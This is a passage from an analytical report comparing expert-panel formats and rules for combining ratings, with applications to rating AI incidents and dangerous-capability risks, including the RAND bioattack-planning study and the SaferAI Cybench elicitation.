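In one experiment, Graefe and Armstrong tested open meetings, Delphi, estimate-talk-estimate and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer. They recruited 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania and formed 11 groups for each method, nearly all with four to six members. Every group answered the same ten factual questions. One question was what share of Americans were aged 65 and over in 2000, given that the share in 1900 was 4.1%.

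The open groups talked until they had a group estimate. The Delphi members sat at separate computers and answered twice, seeing everyone's anonymous estimates and comments in between. Graefe and Armstrong call their third method the nominal group technique, but its members didn't take turns speaking. They made private estimates, discussed the questions freely, and then made private estimates again, a format called estimate-talk-estimate.

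The average error was 5.62 percentage points for the Delphi groups, 5.92 for the estimate-talk-estimate groups, 7.07 for the markets and 7.21 for the open meetings. Delphi's error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant.

Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on two of the ten questions and significantly less accurate on none. Estimate-talk-estimate beat the meetings on one question and lost to them on another. Delphi's two wins are weak evidence, because ten independent tests of two equally good methods, at the usual 5% level, would show two or more significant differences about 9% of the time.

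However, the experiment was also too small to show that the methods are equally good. A standard approximation gives the number of groups that each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

groups per method ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

With 11 groups per method, researchers can reliably detect only a very large difference between methods, about 1.2 standard deviations (*d* = 1.2). A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical group is from the average group. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 63 groups per method. For four formats with panels of five, that means about 1,260 people, which helps to explain why the experiments are usually too small.

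Graefe and Armstrong also compared each group's final answer with the average of its members' first estimates. Over all ten questions, only Delphi was significantly more accurate than that average. The comparison slightly favoured Delphi, because they took the mean of the first estimates but the median of the second estimates, and a wild guess affects a median less. But they also used the median for estimate-talk-estimate, which gained little, so this probably doesn't explain all of Delphi's advantage.

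Conditions in the experiment favoured the open meetings. Nobody had a boss in the room, and Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which members were unlikely to know different things. They expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy or where useful facts are spread among the members, both of which are true of the backup panel. Their expectation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

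### Probability estimates give conflicting results

The best result for estimate-talk-estimate comes from a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues. As Boje and Murnighan describe it, participants estimated how likely a person of a given height or weight was to be a man or a woman. According to Graefe and Armstrong, estimate-talk-estimate was more accurate than open discussion or Delphi. Delphi did no better than open discussion or people working separately, and its second estimates were sometimes worse than its first.

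This suggests that conversation can help when written feedback does not, but later experiments did not find this advantage. Fischer's *When oracles fail* (1981) compared simple averages, discussion until consensus, Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate on probability forecasts. Graefe and Armstrong report that estimate-talk-estimate was no more accurate than open meetings or Delphi.

Boje and Murnighan got the opposite result in an experiment where 324 students answered four questions three times each, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Two of the questions came from Gustafson's experiment, including how many of 100 people who weigh 150 pounds would be men (about 81). The nominal groups talked between rounds, while the Delphi groups exchanged written estimates and reasons. In a third condition, people thought the questions over alone, and the researchers averaged their answers.

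Both the Delphi groups and the averaged individuals were significantly more accurate than the nominal groups. The averaged individuals did slightly better than Delphi, but not significantly. Group size made no difference to accuracy. These results come from a 1978 working paper, and Graefe and Armstrong report that the version published in 1982 found no difference between the nominal groups and Delphi. The safest conclusion is that talking did not improve accuracy here, and it is unclear whether it reduced it.

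In all three conditions, people became more confident from round to round, but the group techniques did not make them more accurate. Some participants tried to win others over by mentioning an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. Members of a panel rating AI incidents could easily do the same with more impressive credentials, so their growing confidence is not a sign that discussion has made their judgements more accurate.

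Since the two experiments shared some questions, the type of question can't fully explain why their results differ. Small differences in procedure may have contributed, such as how long people talk and whether they give estimates or reasons first. Chance may have contributed too, since Boje and Murnighan had only 19 nominal groups and 19 Delphi groups.

### Is the second private estimate better than the first?

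Some groups know more than others, which complicates comparisons between formats. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the same people's estimates before and after a discussion. Most of the recent evidence of this kind comes from the IDEA protocol.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as changes in water temperature and coral bleaching. The groups discussed their first estimates by email for ten days, and 58 participants completed the study. The researchers could score only 13 of the events because the method for recording turtle strandings changed during the study.

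To compare errors about starfish with errors about river flows, the researchers put each question's answers on a scale from 0 (the lowest best guess anyone gave) to 1 (the highest). They then calculated

error = |log₁₀((truth + 1) ÷ (estimate + 1))|

and averaged the results over the questions. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is about 0.30. The medians were as follows:

- a typical individual before discussion scored 0.042
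- a typical group average before discussion scored 0.031
- a typical group average after discussion scored 0.027

If the truth is at the bottom of the scale, these scores correspond to errors of about 10%, 7% and 6% of the scale's length. Averaging therefore reduced the error nearly three times as much as discussion did. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate and two were less accurate.

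The groups' intervals also improved. The researchers had converted them all to 80% confidence, so about 80% should have contained the truth. In a typical group, the intervals for 9 of the 13 events (69%) did so before the discussion and 10 (77%) did afterwards, a difference of only one event. The intervals did not get wider overall, so the groups did not improve simply by being vaguer.

### Better individuals, but not always a better panel

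In the reef study, 44 people changed at least one best guess, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. For a typical person, 67% of the changes were improvements, compared with only 52% for a typical group average.

Members can improve more than their average does because some of their errors cancel out anyway. When error means the squared distance from the truth,

members' average error = error of their average + spread of their estimates

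where the spread is the variance, or the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose the truth is 30% and three panellists estimate 10%, 20% and 60%. Their average is exactly right, so the first term on the right is 0, and the members' average error of 467 consists entirely of spread. If they all move halfway towards the average, they estimate 20%, 25% and 45%. Each panellist is now closer to the truth, and their average error has fallen to 117. The panel's answer is still 30%.

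An AI company should therefore compare its panel's average rating before and after discussion, rather than count how many members improved. If most members improve while the average stays the same, the discussion has brought their ratings closer together, but the company would have got the same number by averaging the initial ratings.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

A larger set of judgements comes from repliCATS, a project that uses IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Making these predictions is roughly like deciding how far to trust a dangerous-capability test, since both require judging the quality of someone else's evidence.

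Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, had 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, assess 25 claims in groups of five. Researchers had already tried to replicate each claim, so the participants' judgements could be checked against the results. For each claim, participants had about 15 minutes to read the material and give a first probability, then about 15 minutes to discuss it.

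Wintle and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a finding that replicates scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the finding doesn't replicate, they score 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

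After discussion, people's Brier scores fell by an average of 0.03 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.04), a modest but real improvement on individual scores that had ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Of the 625 pairs of estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved an average of 13 percentage points towards the right answer, and those that got worse moved an average of 11 points away, for an average gain of about 3 points across all 625 pairs.

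About 68% of the changed estimates were improvements, almost the same as in the reef study. So when experts change their estimates after a structured discussion, they seem to improve them about two times in three. But the 0.03 improvement is in individuals' scores, and part of it may come from members' estimates moving closer together, as in the example of the three panellists.

The average of all 25 people's judgements was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, compare this with 61% to 86% in earlier projects that used surveys or prediction markets. The projects used different sets of claims, so the comparison doesn't show that IDEA is better than a survey. The 86% came from a survey without any discussion, on 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

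Fraser and colleagues add that some participants may already have known the replication results. Wintle and colleagues left out ten claims that had been in the news, and facilitators asked anyone confident they knew a result to stay out of the discussion. A company that tests its panel on past AI incidents would have the same problem, since specialists tend to remember the famous ones.

### Forecasts of political events

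IDEA also performed well against both a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market in a forecasting tournament on geopolitical events (Hanea and colleagues, 2017). Hanea and colleagues write that some of the results were not statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect important effects. Giving more weight to people with a better record also improved the group's forecasts, so not every gain in the study came from discussion.

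Discussion may make people's errors more alike. A simple average works well when overestimates offset underestimates, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone has picked up from the same confident speaker. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this with geopolitical forecasts and found that they were somewhat less independent after discussion, but that the group's improvement in accuracy made up for this.

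### Discussion or a second look?

The reef study had no control group whose members just answered twice. The paper acknowledges that people might have improved only because they could reconsider their answers. This is a serious possibility, since even people who received no feedback improved in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment on economic and political forecasts.

The participants' comments suggest that feedback helped some of them discover from the graphs that they had misread a question, which is hard to notice alone. The largest improvements on the starfish question came mostly from clarifying its wording. For an AI panel, this suggests that discussion will help most when members have understood the question differently or when one of them has a fact the others lack, and less when everyone has read the same clear report.

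To separate the effect of discussion from that of reconsidering alone, a company could have half its panellists reconsider their ratings alone on some incidents and discuss them on others. If the ratings improve equally either way, the company can skip the discussion.

The table brings the results together. "Simple average" always means the average of private answers without discussion.

| Study | What it compared | People and task | Result |
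|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe and Wright's 1999 review | Delphi and simple averages | 16 studies | Delphi won 12, lost 2, tied 2 |
| The same review | Delphi and open discussion | 8 studies | Delphi won 5, lost 1, tied 2 |
| Gustafson's 1973 experiment | Estimate-talk-estimate, Delphi, open discussion | Probability that a person is a man or a woman | Estimate-talk-estimate was most accurate |
| *When oracles fail* | Estimate-talk-estimate, Delphi, discussion to consensus | Probability forecasts | No difference |
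| Boje and Murnighan | Nominal groups, Delphi, simple averages | 324 students, four questions | Nominal groups were least accurate in the 1978 version |
| Sniezek's experiment | Delphi, discussion to consensus, simple averages | Students forecasting sales | Error 2.3% lower with Delphi and 0.8% lower with consensus than with the average |
| Graefe and Armstrong | Delphi, estimate-talk-estimate, open meetings, markets | 227 students, ten factual questions | No significant overall difference |
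| The reef study | IDEA before and after discussion | 58 participants, 13 events | Group error fell from 0.031 to 0.027 |
| Wintle and colleagues | IDEA before and after discussion | 25 researchers and students, 25 claims | Individuals' Brier scores fell by 0.03 |
| Hanea and colleagues | IDEA, simple averages, a prediction market | Geopolitical forecasts | IDEA did well, but some results were not significant |

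None of these experiments compared IDEA directly with Delphi or with the full nominal group technique. IDEA's second estimates were better than its first, but that doesn't show that IDEA is more accurate than Delphi, which also usually beat the simple average in Rowe and Wright's review.

### When the answer is a level on a scale

All the tasks in the table have numerical answers or outcomes that someone can check. A severity rating from 1 to 5 is more like a doctor's rating of whether an operation is appropriate, or a reviewer's score for a grant proposal. The accuracy of such ratings is harder to check because no later event settles whether a proposal deserved a 2 or a 3. When reviewers' scores at the US National Institutes of Health move closer together after discussion, we know that the reviewers agree more, but not whether their scores are more accurate.

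Following up the grants years later would help, but it is difficult because reviewers' scores decide which projects get money, and funded projects have a better chance of succeeding. AI panels have a similar problem when engineers repair a fault because it got a high rating.

The US drug committees are a partial exception, because the fall in later boxed warnings after they adopted simultaneous voting is evidence about the quality of real decisions. But the committees voted on whether to recommend a drug rather than rating harm on several levels, and they changed only how they voted, not the rest of the meeting format.

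For severity, it may be more useful to count wrong escalation decisions than wrong levels. Suppose an incident's right level is 3, which is also the threshold for telling senior management. Ratings of 2 and 4 are both off by one level, but only a rating of 2 would leave management uninformed. A format could therefore bring ratings closer to the right level on average while panels using it miss more of the incidents that should be escalated.

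### From students and almanacs to AI incidents

The results apply best to an AI panel that estimates the probability of an event by a deadline, such as a fault deleting another customer's backups within six months. The geopolitical forecasts and some of the reef questions are quite similar to this task, but the almanac questions are less so. Graefe and Armstrong cite evidence that calibration findings from general-knowledge questions may not apply to forecasts, because the two involve different kinds of uncertainty.

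Students also differ from an AI company's staff in ways that could favour either side. Staff know more about the subject, so they have more to tell one another, which should make discussion more useful. But they also have careers to protect, and an experiment in which nobody has a boss can't measure how much a senior person's opening remark will reduce the panel's accuracy. That effect is probably largest in open discussion.

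Another difficulty is that studies use the same name for different formats. Graefe and Armstrong's "nominal groups" talked freely, while Boje and Murnighan's spoke in turn. Sniezek's Delphi groups continued until they reached consensus, but Graefe and Armstrong's stopped after two rounds even if members still disagreed. If two studies disagree about whether Delphi is more accurate than other formats, both may be right about the version they tested.

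Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the evidence for three established protocols: IDEA, the Sheffield method (in which experts try to agree after a discussion) and Cooke's method (in which experts don't discuss their answers, and those who do better on test questions get more weight). They knew of no experiment that had compared the three with enough participants to give a clear answer. They also found no study of how facilitators influence the group in such protocols, although facilitators are central to IDEA and the Sheffield method.

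In a small 2020 study of the Sheffield method, three experts' agreed judgement was better than any of their initial estimates. This shows that consensus can work when someone runs the discussion well, but one group of three people is weak evidence of how another panel would do.

An AI company or a safety institute could run a more relevant test with past incidents whose full consequences are now known. It could, for example, choose 40 little-known incidents that caused financial losses. Each panel would see only what people knew on the first day, with some facts given to just one or two members, as in a real investigation. The organisers would assign panels to the four formats at random and compare each final rating with the level that matches the eventual loss. They could also collect a private rating from everyone at the start, even in the open-discussion panels, to see whether each format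 beats the simple average of these ratings.

Collecting those ratings would slightly change open discussion, because people who have written down a view may defend it more firmly. The organisers could avoid this by collecting them in only half of the open panels. The test would also only cover harms that can be measured in money, or perhaps in injuries or hours of lost service. It couldn't show which format is most accurate on harms such as damage to public trust, where people can disagree about the level even when they have a full account of what happened.

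## How should individual ratings be combined into one?

A panel that ends with private ratings still needs a rule for turning them into one, a step that researchers call aggregation. The rule can decide what happens to an incident. These are the backup panel's private ratings before and after its turn-taking meeting:

| Ratings | Median | Mean | Rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
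| Second: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |

Escalation to senior management starts at 3. The first set of ratings reaches 3 only if the company takes the mean and rounds it. The second set reaches 3 under every rule. As with a consensus rule in Delphi, the company should choose its rule for combining ratings before anyone rates.

A missing panellist can change the median as well as the mean. Without C's rating of 2, the first ratings would be 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their median would be 3, halfway between 2 and 4, which is high enough to escalate.

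A mean also assumes that the steps between levels are equal. On the ordinary scale, the split panel's first ratings average 2.8, so its incident looks less serious than one that everyone rates 3. Suppose the company instead thinks each level is twice as bad as the one below, and so scores the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The split panel's incident then looks worse, because its ratings average 5.8 and the unanimous 3 becomes a 4. How much worse one level is than another is a value judgement, so neither scale is simply correct.

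The median avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings. But it also doesn't reflect how high the highest ratings are, so ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 and ratings of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 both have a median of 2.

### Three ways to average probabilities

Suppose five panellists put the chance of another incident at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 1.5, so

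combined odds = (0.053 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.248

combined probability = 0.248 ÷ 1.248 ≈ 20%

This gives the same answer as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The three rules differ more when someone gives an extreme estimate:

| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 30, 60% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1, 10, 20, 30, 60% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
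| 1, 1, 1, 1, 60% | 13% | 1% | 3% |

The mean makes sense when panellists hold rival views and nobody knows whose is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is their mean, 5.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds suits panellists working from the same evidence, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). When their evidence is independent, any average understates the combined evidence. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 80% for a separate reason, their odds of 4 multiply to 16, which gives a combined probability of 94%. Some forecasters therefore "extremise" by multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1, which has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. However, a multiplier of 1.5 would lower the 20% above to 11%. A safety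 panel shouldn't do this unless its own record shows that its estimates are too close to 50%.

Averaging log-odds also has some practical support. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, prefers it because it worked better in tests. If the good runs give about 95% and one run in five fails, the failure lowers the mean by about 9 percentage points but the log-odds average by only about 4. The method is weak at the extremes, since a single 0% makes the combined odds zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) keeps that result unless someone else has answered 100%, in which case it returns 50%. A panel could avoid the problem by not allowing answers of 0% or 100%.

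The median is best when somebody may have misread the question or misplaced a decimal point. Often the choice hardly matters. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, the mean of ten AI forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. For a panel rating hazards, the mean is probably the safest default, because a lone warning like the 60% in the table's last row still affects it.

### Averaging ranges

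Averaging the lowest and highest values separately, as IDEA usually does, can produce a range that nobody believes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert who is 90% sure a value lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6. Averaging the probabilities instead would spread them from 0 to 11.

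Averaging best guesses has a similar problem. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, their best guesses averaged 533. The true number was 200, and the median of their combined probability distributions was close to it. Across 570 such questions, averaging the best guesses typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions and taking the median.

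Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, found the same weakness in the reef study's data. In a typical group, averaged ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 77% of the time, compared with 85% for ranges derived from averaged probabilities. The averaged ranges were narrower, though, so they were more informative when they did contain the truth. A panel that spreads 100 points over the severity levels and averages the points for each level is already averaging probabilities.

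### Agreed and calculated ratings

Members can agree on a single rating instead of calculating one from their individual ratings. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compared five protocols for health decisions, some ending in agreement and others in a calculation, and found little or no evidence for choosing between them.

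An agreed rating hides how far apart the members were and who gave way. Soares and colleagues warn that such a rating can make the panel look more certain than its members are. Facilitators of the Sheffield method try to limit this by asking members what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the discussion, so that they don't have to pretend to share a belief.

A calculated rating may be one that no member agrees with. If two panellists rate an incident 1 and two rate it 5, the mean is 3, which all four think is wrong. A calculated rating also comes without reasons. A panel can address both problems by calculating the rating from private answers and then agreeing on a paragraph that explains why members differ.

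### Giving better judges more weight

The simplest calculations count everyone equally. Cooke's method, also called the classical model, bases the weights on test questions instead. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how it works:

1. Experts answer test questions from their field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will, as well as the questions that the panel cares about. For each, they give a low value (with a 5% chance that the truth is lower), a middle value (50%) and a high value (95%).
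2. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The **calibration score** is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those percentages by luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
4. The **information score** measures how much narrower the expert's answers are than an even spread over the whole scale.
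5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

For *M* test questions, the calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2*M* × sum of *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range and *p* is the expected share. The information score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p* ÷ *r*), where *r* is the share of the scale that the range covers, and the organiser averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, values of 5, 50 and 95 score 0 because they say nothing beyond an even spread, while 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.22.

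Here are three members of the backup panel after ten test questions, with invented answers and no cut-off:

| Panellist | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 51% |
| D | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 48% |
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.004 | under 1% |

A gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten, so A's answers get almost no weight. A is the most senior member, and no rule that ignores performance would have given A so little weight. This is part of the method's appeal and probably also a reason companies might avoid it.

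### Does weighting beat equal weights?

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts. They used 80% of each study's test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. The performance-weighted answers had a little lower average calibration score (0.43 against 0.54) but were much more informative.

That is a win on the classical model's own score, which rewards what the weights are designed to improve. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite an analysis of older studies that used a different measure and found the performance-weighted middle value closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons. But they describe another test in which performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, and one covering 40 studies that found no significant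 difference. They argue that both of these tests were biased against performance weights because each removed one question at a time.

The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

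Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the reef study's eight groups. The typical combined score rose from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.50 and 0.60 with the two best versions, again because the answers were more informative. The test favors the method because they scored the groups on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights. They conclude that improvement is not guaranteed.

The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of it, depending on the questions included. Hemming also shows in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* that an expert whose ranges contain nine of ten true answers can still get a calibration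 score of 0.003. This can happen if nine of the expert's middle estimates are exactly right, because the scoring rules count an exact hit as falling in the range below the estimate.

The newest objection is that when test questions share a cause, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss many of them at once (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

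### Test questions for an AI panel

Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the future to questions about the past, and questions from the panel's own subject to those from a neighbouring one. For a panel that estimates the harm from faults in AI agents, the options might look like this:

| | Answer not yet known | Answer known to the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Same subject** | Most desirable: how many customers will report deleted files next month? | Reasonable: how much did an unpublished past incident cost? |
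| **Neighbouring subject** | Reasonable: what will a new model score on a coding benchmark? | Last resort: how long did a past cloud outage last? |

Panellists can be tested on predicting benchmark scores they haven't seen, which are plentiful and easy to check. But if a new model is unexpectedly strong, all its scores will be high, so ten scores from one model provide much less evidence of a panellist's skill than ten independent questions would. These tests also measure how well someone predicts a model's ability, which may have little to do with predicting harm.

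Past incidents are closer to the panel's real task, but their "known" answers may be unreliable. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* pointed out that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did and that developers tend to publicise successes. A company's own confidential incidents, with audited costs, would be better.

The classical model is a poor fit for severity levels because it works with continuous quantities such as money or hours. A version for categories exists, but Hanea and Nane write that it is rarely used and needs many more test questions. They advise at least 15 even for the standard version, which is a lot of work for a panel that meets once about one incident. A standing panel could instead record its ordinary forecasts, check them as outcomes arrive, and use equal weights until it has checked a few dozen.

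Weighting also has a political side. Soares and colleagues call it "meritocratic" and equal weighting egalitarian, and they note that unequal weights may favour people who are well informed but biased. For example, an engineer who built the faulty agent could do well on the test questions but still play down the fault.

### Rules for decisions about safety

A company could base escalation on individual ratings instead of an average, for example by escalating whenever any two members privately rate an incident 4 or more. Both sets of ratings from the backup panel would trigger this rule, because D and E gave ratings of at least 4 each time. Requiring two members prevents one person who reads "plausible" very broadly from triggering escalation alone.

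Any such rule trades missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose each of five panellists has a 50% chance of giving a serious incident 4 or more and a 10% chance of doing so for a minor one, independently of the others. Of 100 incidents, 10 are serious:

| Escalate if 4 or more comes from | Serious incidents missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 0.3 | 37 |
| Any two members | 1.9 | 7 |
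| Any three members (a median of 4 or more) | 5 | 0.8 |

Requiring two members instead of one to raise an alarm avoids about 30 false alarms but misses 1.6 more serious incidents, which is about 19 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Requiring three instead of two avoids about two false alarms per extra miss. With these invented numbers, the two-member rule is best if a missed incident is between 2 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could mean mass casualties, one member should be enough to raise an alarm.

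The calculation depends on independent ratings, so the rule would work badly in an open meeting, where D might say 3 after hearing A. The calculation also depends on the panel's size. The chance that a minor incident triggers the two-member rule rises from 8% with five members to 26% with ten.

Different decisions may need different rules for combining ratings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates can be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. A panel could use its second-highest estimate to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards, and its mean to rank faults for repair.

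Whichever rule the panel uses, the person who receives the rating should also see the spread. "Level 2" could mean that all five members chose 2, or that they chose 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. "Median 2, range 1 to 5, two members at 4 or above" fits on one line and prompts the reader to ask why. The panel should also attach the reasons of anyone whose rating was far from its own, in that person's words. If the panel took the median of the first ratings, the reader would get a 2, and the only warning about the other deployments would be in D's note.

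## What have panels rating AI risks done so far?

Since 2023, four expert panels have rated AI risks in versions of these formats and left records detailed enough to show how the format affected the result. Three judged how much an AI model would help an attacker, and the fourth compared 24 kinds of risk. None rated an incident, so they resemble a company's dangerous-capability panel more than the backup panel.

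### Eight adjudicators and a half-point fall

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped teams of researchers plan a biological attack. The main comparison was between eight teams with a model and the internet and four teams with the internet alone.

Eight adjudicators then scored how feasible the plans were, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation. Each adjudicator scored the plans before a two-day meeting. At the meeting, the adjudicator who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, and the one who had given it the highest score spoke next. The others added anything new, and everyone submitted a final score.

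Mouton and colleagues call this a Delphi method, but it is estimate-talk-estimate, because the adjudicators met in person and heard who held the extreme views. It is also close to the RAND/UCLA method, whose manual the paper cites for the scale.

To combine the two kinds of feasibility, they took the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets a 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3. Giving the uneven plan a lower score makes sense when an attack needs both parts to work. A company could use the same rule for a model that is dangerous only if it can both find a security flaw and exploit it.

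Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the others (3.30 against 3.52). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The study found no sign that the models helped, but it had so few plans that it could detect only a difference of about 1 point or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

The format seems to have affected the scores more than the models did. Plans that went through formal adjudication lost more than 0.50 points on average, over twice the difference between the two groups of teams.

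There are two plausible explanations for this fall. One is anchoring, since the adjudicators heard the lowest scorer's opinion of every plan first, and this would make the final scores worse than the first ones. The other is that the discussion improved the scores. A plan can fail because of a single flaw, so an adjudicator who has spotted one gives the others a good reason to lower their scores, while someone who has spotted a strength can rarely raise them as much. Letting the highest scorer speak first for a random half of the plans would help to tell these explanations apart.

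One clear advantage of this order is that the panel hears from both extremes. On the backup panel, A would speak first and E second, so the other deployments would probably come up within minutes. But A is the most senior member and would speak first every time A chose the lowest rating.

A drop of about half a point has little effect on the comparison between plans written with and without a model if they all go through the same process, but it can change the ranking if some don't. The highest score in the study, 5.24, went to a plan from one of three extra teams, which had started late. Only four adjudicators scored it, and it didn't go through formal adjudication. The best adjudicated plan got 5.11. If the late plan had also lost half a point, it would have come second with about 4.74, so the scores don't show which of the two plans was better.

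The same problem would affect a company that compares models over time. If it held a full meeting for this year's model but, to save effort, only collected written scores for next year's, the second model could be rated half a point more dangerous without being any more capable. A shift of that size could also move a score across a fixed threshold. Half a point on a 9-point scale is about a quarter of a level on a scale from 1 to 5, enough to lower the backup panel's second average from 3.2 to 2.95, just below the line for telling senior management.

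Mouton and colleagues also write that the adjudicators mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly. They suggest that future panels discuss only the plans with large disagreements. This would save time but could make scores less comparable. For example, two plans might both average 4 at first, one because everyone gave it a 4 and the other because its scores ran from 2 to 6. The panel would discuss only the second, and if discussion lowered its average by half a point, it would look safer merely because people had disagreed about it. A panel that discusses only some items should keep everyone's first scores and use them for comparisons.

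Later assessments of newer models have been more worrying. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude from conversations with three 2024 models that these could already guide a motivated user.

### Two groups and two answers

SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring and managing AI risks, tried the IDEA protocol on a narrower question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The only information the experts had about the model was the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. They also had a baseline from professional forecasters, who put the chance of success without any model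 at 25%.

The experts answered this question for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle they read a description, entered a probability and a short reason in a shared spreadsheet, talked for five minutes, and then estimated again. They worked in two separate groups, and the organisers put people from the same organisation in different groups.

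Of the 20 people invited to the panel, 11 accepted, nine came and seven stayed to the end. After the workshop, Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two people who had misread the question. The published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from five people, three in group A and two in group B.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a paper about using language models as panellists, later calculated that the two groups' final estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The individual answers that Murray and colleagues published show how this came about. These are the group averages before and after each discussion:

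| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% | 1 point |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% | 14 points |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 9 points |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 25 points |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 34 points |

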